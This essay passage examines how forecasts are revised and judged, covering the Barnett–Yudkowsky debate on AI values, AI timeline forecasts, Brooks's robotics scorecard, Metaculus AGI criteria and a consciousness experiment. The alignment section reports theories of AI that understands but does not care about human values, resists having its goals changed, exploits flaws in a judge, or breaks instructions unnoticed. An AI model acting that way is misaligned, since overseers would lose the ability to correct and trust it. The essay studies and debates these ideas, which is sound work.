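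The original forecast failed, and citing Anthropic to show that it came true is an evasion. A record from March 2025 in which Amodei limited the forecast to companies like his own would reverse that verdict. It is undecided whether the industry has since reached 90%, which would make the forecast late rather than simply wrong. The best evidence would be a count of the code that a large sample of companies put into use.

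### What alignment writers said about human values

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on the forum LessWrong. It concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for two decades that advanced AI would probably pursue the wrong goals. Barnett's argument goes like this:

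1. MIRI's writers treated it as a major difficulty to build something that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can.
2. GPT-4 can do this. People can describe a situation to it and get a sensible moral judgement.
3. That part of the problem was therefore easier than MIRI had suggested, and its writers should be somewhat less pessimistic.

MIRI did not predict that AI wouldn't understand human values, and Barnett explicitly did not accuse it of that, though people often summarise the dispute as being about whether it did. In 2013 MIRI's Rob Bensinger published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Nate Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) that even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that makes people happy by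 wiring up their brains, and wrote that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant".

Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett rests on the same distinction. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. The text in dispute is his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building and throws her clear. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In 2024 he added a note saying that the essay was about the complexity of what an AI would have to *want*, not about what a superintelligence could understand. The older texts support him on this, so he didn't invent the distinction after GPT-4.

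The old texts also support Barnett's narrower point. A page by Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, treats "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" as a problem in its own right. Bostrom called writing out human values in code "hopelessly out of reach". He also warned that researchers could not put off the problem "until the AI has developed enough reason to easily understand our intentions", because by then it would resist having its goals changed. That suggests understanding would come too late to be useful, but GPT-4 understood people's intentions quite well in 2023, when its developers could still retrain it as they liked.

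MIRI's defenders answer the second step on technical grounds, arguing that a judge that is right in ordinary cases may not be safe to use as a goal. If it wrongly approves of one terrible outcome in a million, a few thousand test questions are unlikely to reveal the problem, but a powerful system that searches billions of outcomes for the highest score may well find the mistakes. Barnett had claimed only that GPT-4 judges about as well as people do, and people presumably make such mistakes too.

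How much confidence MIRI should have lost depends on how much of its pessimism came from this difficulty. Suppose someone thought alignment could fail in two independent ways, with a 60% chance that nobody could specify human values and a 75% chance that nobody could make an AI care about them. The chance of failure would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.25, or 90%. If the first problem goes away completely, the chance of failure drops to 75%. But someone who had always given the second problem a 90% chance, and the first almost none, would still put the chance of failure at about 90%. MIRI's writers did not publish such a breakdown, and one they reconstructed from memory now would not convince a critic.

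Yudkowsky is right that he never predicted a failure of understanding, and saying so is not moving the goalposts. It is still unclear whether Barnett's argument should make him and his colleagues less confident in their views. A text from before about 2020 that ranked the two problems by difficulty would do much to settle that question.

The claim that AI won't care is still open, and in its usual form it concerns only superintelligence, so no current system can refute it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in November 2026 about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Anyone who thinks this apparent niceness hardly matters should say what they expect the next few models to do, for instance when a model could break its instructions unnoticed.

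### Patel, Erdil and the same report

Dwarkesh Patel earlier argued that AI progress would be slower because AI can't learn on the job. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), in June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would do someone's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

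Patel stated his old view, his new one and his reasons for the change, as a forecaster should. He changed the mechanism he expects. He still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that poor learning holds current models back in ordinary jobs, but he now thinks that AI can automate AI research first and that the resulting progress would bring the rest. The new claim rules out much more than his 2025 remark that AGI would still need "X, Y, and Z" in 2030.

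His main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Hardly anybody expected this. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected something similar around 2054. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, since progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One of his friends thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier from ideas they already had. That may be true, but it is easy to pick the right combination once somebody has shown that it works. A computer can also check many proofs with little computation, while testing a new way of training a model may take a large experiment.

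Erdil offers a useful rival view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that around 2045 AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does. By November 2026 his median forecast for full automation was 2040. The two milestones may not be quite the same, but he too seems to have moved his date earlier, though by less than Patel. He gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve its own software enough to compress a decade of progress into months, without much more computing power. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

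These views are closer than they sound. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and Erdil's is 20%. Such an explosion would then be 2.75 times as probable on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's, and its absence would be about 1.8 times (0.8 ÷ 0.45) as probable on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. Either man could be wrong and reasonably keep much of his theory. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at about human speed, but Kokotajlo expects at least as much, so these predictions don't help distinguish their views either.

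Patel's change was a refinement in form, but it is undecided whether he moved too far or whether Erdil moved far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects the new forecasts of Patel, Kokotajlo's group and others, and describes them as responses to the METR report. It would be a mistake to judge by how many people have changed their minds, because if the report is wrong, their forecasts are probably all wrong.

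The best evidence for deciding between Patel's and Erdil's views would come from a company whose computing power stopped growing while its AI kept improving. If progress continued to speed up, Erdil should move a long way towards Patel's view, and if it slowed down, Patel should move back. No company is likely to stop adding computing power to test this, so the next best evidence is an estimate of how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra computing power for experiments.

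## Writing predictions so that later revisions can be judged

Several of the disputes over Kurzweil's gadgets, "transitory" inflation and the AI forecasts for 2027 are about details the predictor could have specified in a few minutes by writing *resolution criteria*. These are rules, set in advance, for which observations will count as the prediction coming true or failing. A predictor who writes them can still revise the prediction later, but everyone can see what the revision changes.

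### Rewriting a vague forecast

Suppose the engineer who sent the warehouse owner videos of robots now says, "AI will soon let robots unload lorries." The owner can't decide about a ten-year lease on the strength of that. The engineer could turn it into a usable forecast in eight steps:

1. State the target and the proxy separately. "I care about whether a warehouse can manage without human unloaders. The test is whether robots at three ordinary warehouses unload 95% of the boxes that arrive over 30 working days, for less per box than people cost."
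2. Define the terms. "The boxes arrive loose and in at least ten sizes. Nobody steers the robots. A person may free a stuck robot or answer its question, but only once per lorry."
3. Set a date and a probability. "I give this a 60% chance by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2033." With two dates, a reader can work out what a miss should cost. If 2030 passes without success, the chance for 2033 falls to 50%.
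4. List the conditions, and say how likely they are to fail. "I withdraw the forecast if the government bans such robots from warehouses, which I think is 3% likely." Without the number, the engineer could later claim to have expected a ban all along.
5. Say what rivals expect. "My colleague thinks robot hands will hold things up, and gives 15% for 2030." Success by then would be four times as probable on the engineer's view as on the colleague's, and failure about twice as probable on the colleague's.
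6. Name the excuses that would be fair. "If the robots can do the work but cost too much, I was wrong about prices and right about AI. They should then pass everything except the cost test by the end of 2030."
7. Choose a judge. "The editor of our trade magazine, who has no stake in this, will visit the warehouses and decide. If she can't tell, I was wrong."
8. Keep the original. "I wrote this on 5 December 2026 and won't edit it. Comments go underneath, with dates."

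A predictor who has money on the result makes a poor judge of it. The person who set up the prediction market *In what year will we have AGI?* also bets in it, so they promised to apply the explicit criteria first and leave any remaining judgement call to other people.

A bet helps because an opponent reads the wording closely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed over how soon AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with a deadline at the end of 2025. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the same question, people argued beforehand about whether a model released after the contest could qualify by solving that year's problems. They agreed that the decision was up to Christiano and Yudkowsky. It was a good time to argue about this because nobody yet knew which side either answer would favor.

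### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps an unusually careful public record of his predictions, but most of the argument over it has arisen because it lacks a limit on human help like the engineer's. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his first scorecard, Brooks (2019) left the original post unchanged, including its typing errors, and copied its tables with a new column for dated updates. "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028" means that it will happen by then. He colours a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

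Most of Brooks's predictions are NETs ("no earlier than" a given date), which come true if nothing happens before then. Being right would mean little if everybody had expected slow progress, but in 2018 executives were confidently forecasting faster progress. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 of their forecasts about self-driving cars. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and by Brooks's count none has come true. A NET can still be right and give readers a poor idea of when something will happen. Brooks said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he marks the prediction correct but admits that it was probably "wildly optimistic".

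| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's grade | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with any pick-up point | NET 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Waymo seems to offer this already |
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right (language models) | Language models are deep learning |
| A deployed conversational agent with long-term context | 2025 | Too optimistic | A lenient grader might count current chatbots |
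| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right | He graded it 18 months early |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Too optimistic | None |

In January 2025, Brooks added the label "hemming and hawing" for systems that seem to do what he had said would take much longer, but that depend on people working out of sight. He applied it to Waymo's taxis in San Francisco, which he says look and feel like the service he hadn't expected before 2032. Remote staff help the cars when needed. During a power cut in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

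sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025) defended Waymo on the forum Hacker News, and sashank_1509 complained that Brooks's bar was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did would clear it. A year later a commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, another discussion there, accused him of "rules lawyering".

Brooks's earlier writing partly clears him of moving the goalposts. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent his objection to remote help after Waymo succeeded. But Waymo's remote staff don't drive. They answer queries from the car and tell it where to go, which the 2019 comment doesn't cover. A numerical limit on how often the car could need help would have covered this. One commenter in 2025 suggested that a car which needs help every mile or two isn't self-driving, but one which needs it every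 20 or 100 miles is. Brooks reports a belief that the cars need help every few miles, and says the companies don't advertise the figure.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks relaxed the definition for his prediction about 50 cities to include services with remote helpers. He announced the change, and it made the prediction easier to refute, but only slightly, because Waymo would still have to go from ten cities to 50 in a single year. He didn't relax the definition for his 2032 prediction, where doing so might have lost him the grade. His best remaining defence is that he wrote "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, and Waymo often chooses the spot itself. "Too pessimistic", with a note about the remote staff, would probably be a fairer grade.

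The grade for the "next big thing" is harder to defend. Brooks correctly said that it would build on published papers, and the main paper behind language models dates from 2017. But he also said it would be "beyond deep learning", and in his 2026 scorecard he describes language models as built on the same sort of networks with many more layers.

Someone other than the forecaster should keep a copy of the predictions, even if the original record is never edited. In his 2019 tables, Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops would come no earlier than 2022, but his 2026 tables give the year as 2021. This is probably a copying error, and it doesn't change the grade, because Brooks holds that no such service existed even in 2023. In the 2025 discussion where sashank_1509 and mvdtnz argued about remote staff, a commenter sensibly suggested that a credible scorecard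 should be hosted on a third party's site.

Brooks's five newer predictions, for the decade to 2036, are looser. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands. He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

### When the criteria miss the target

Forecasters can also agree on exact criteria for the wrong thing. In January 2020 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a question about the arrival of the first artificial general intelligence. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A single system had to:

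- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

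A typical college-educated person can do all four tasks, but as with chess, a machine might do them and little else, and many people wouldn't call that AGI. Writers still quoted the forecast as a date for AGI, and nobody knew how many forecasters had read the criteria rather than just the question's title.

Metaculus changed the question's title to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, though the web address still contains the old name. It was right to change the title rather than the criteria, because people had already made forecasts under those criteria, and new ones would have changed what the forecasts meant. Metaculus also has a harder question about "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the criteria for that question in March 2026 included a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to unmask the machine, assembling a complicated model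 car, and averaging 90% on a broad exam.

The easier question was still hard to judge. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), ended as "Ambiguous", so it gives no guidance on what would have won that medal. The limit on SAT papers is hard to check because AI companies seldom publish their training data. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, said that only the video game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the other three tasks to three different models, and the criteria call for a single system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had expected the Turing test to be the hardest. Perhaps the game lasted longer because AI companies had little reason to try it.

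If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The author picks the experts, so the vote is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

The harder question has changed too. Forecasting AI Futures quotes a version that also required at least 75% in every subject of the exam, but by March 2026 only the average counted, so forecasts from before and after the change are about slightly different events. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the estimate moved from September 2032 in March to April 2030 in early December. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money market, put the chance that even these criteria are too easy at 76%. That market's result will depend on whether its author feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI.

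### Two theories of consciousness

Supporters of rival theories can also write the criteria together. In an *adversarial collaboration*, they agree on an experiment and each theory's predictions before anyone collects data. The Cogitate consortium did this for two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), championed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with help from the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), proposed by Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how far a system works as an integrated whole. IIT's supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex.

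*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the results were published, and Dehaene and Tononi both signed it. The researchers then showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with scanners or electrodes inside the skull. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported a mixed outcome.

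| Question | GNWT | IIT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prefrontal cortex have to represent what a person sees? | Yes | No | It represented some features of the images but not others |
| How long does the activity last? | Short bursts when an image appears and disappears | As long as the image | Lasting activity at the back; at the front, generally no burst when the image disappeared |
| Which areas work in step? | The back and the front | Areas at the back | Some link between front and back; no lasting synchrony within the back |

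IIT's supporters wrote that two of their three predictions had succeeded and that the results fit their view that consciousness doesn't need the prefrontal cortex. They accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed. Ferrante and colleagues took that failure more seriously because, under IIT, the connections within the network specify an experience.

The consortium declared no winner, and GNWT's supporters also published their own reading of the data. They can't easily blame the instruments for the missing burst. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the researchers detected responses to disappearing images elsewhere in the brain, and strong responses at the same prefrontal sites when images appeared.

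Both sides had agreed in advance how to interpret the results, yet they still disagree about how much the failures matter. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* gives one reason. The predictions were new, but each was some distance from the core of its theory and needed many auxiliary assumptions about brains and measurements. Suppose a prediction needs one auxiliary assumption that is 90% likely, and the rivals all expect the prediction to fail. By Dorling's formula, a failure then divides the odds on the theory by 10. If the prediction needs five such assumptions, all independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and a failure divides the odds by only 2.4. The two sides could have written down how likely they thought each assumption was before they saw the data.

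The collaboration did end any argument about what the theories had predicted, which no one managed to do for Marx's theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which will use monkeys and mice. Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a supporter of GNWT, are among those behind it.

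### Tests that people can game

A critic could object that people may work toward passing a fixed test without making any progress on what the test was meant to measure. For example, an AI company could train a model specifically to play *Montezuma's Revenge* and learn little about general intelligence.

Using several tests helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a system that has reached the target passes each test 90% of the time, a system that has not reached it passes each test 20% of the time, and the results are independent.

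| Rule | Passes if it has reached the target | Passes if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 90% | 20% |
| Pass at least two of three | 97% | 10% |
| Pass all three | 73% | 0.8% |

Requiring a system to pass two out of three tests produces fewer false passes and fewer false failures than using a single test. Requiring all three nearly eliminates false passes, but more than a quarter of the systems that deserve to pass will fail. Metaculus took that risk when it required all four tasks. Extra tests add very little if the same trick works on all of them.

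Including tests of different difficulty also helps. In each of five areas, *Hurtling through 2026* pairs a task that the author gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year with a harder one at about 20%. If AI manages nearly all of the hard tasks, the author was too cautious, which a single easy test in each area wouldn't have revealed. One of the ten forecasts still turned out to be more ambiguous than the author had assumed.

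Some tests turn out to be flawed, so predictors need a rule for amending them. A simple rule would be that only the judge can change a test, nobody can change it after a system has attempted it, and forecasts made under the old wording are still graded by that wording. The deadline matters because people find it much easier to agree on a fair change when they don't know whom it will help. The extension of the supersymmetry bet was fair partly because the collider had hardly started running. ARC Prize avoids the problem by giving each new test a new number and leaving the old scores alone. Brooks introduced "hemming and hawing" too late, when Waymo was already carrying passengers. Someone who discovers a flaw after the result should let the original grade stand and publish the objection beside it.

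### How much precision is worth the trouble

Good criteria take a lot of work. The Cogitate paper has 41 authors, Brooks has spent eight years on his scorecards, and the engineer's seven words about lorries grew to nearly 200. Writing a good question still takes thought, but grading is getting easier. *Hurtling through 2026* delegated much of its grading to two AI models.

A loose prediction is good enough if nobody will rely on it and its author won't claim credit for it later. Researchers trying out a new idea often don't know yet what would make a good test, and requiring eight lines might only make them keep the idea to themselves. Loose terms can also work between people who trust each other. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. They could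 have kept arguing over what "clear" meant, but Koch conceded in 2023. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* says that Cogitate's results supported his concession.

Most predictions need only a date, a probability and one outcome that would count as failure, which take about a minute to write. The full version is worth the effort when somebody is about to spend money because of the forecast, as the warehouse owner is, or when the author hopes to cite it later as proof of foresight. Some predictions are better left out. In 2018, with Bitcoin at around $14,000, Brooks nearly predicted when it would fall to $200, but he dropped the idea because he had no experience of pricing cryptocurrencies.
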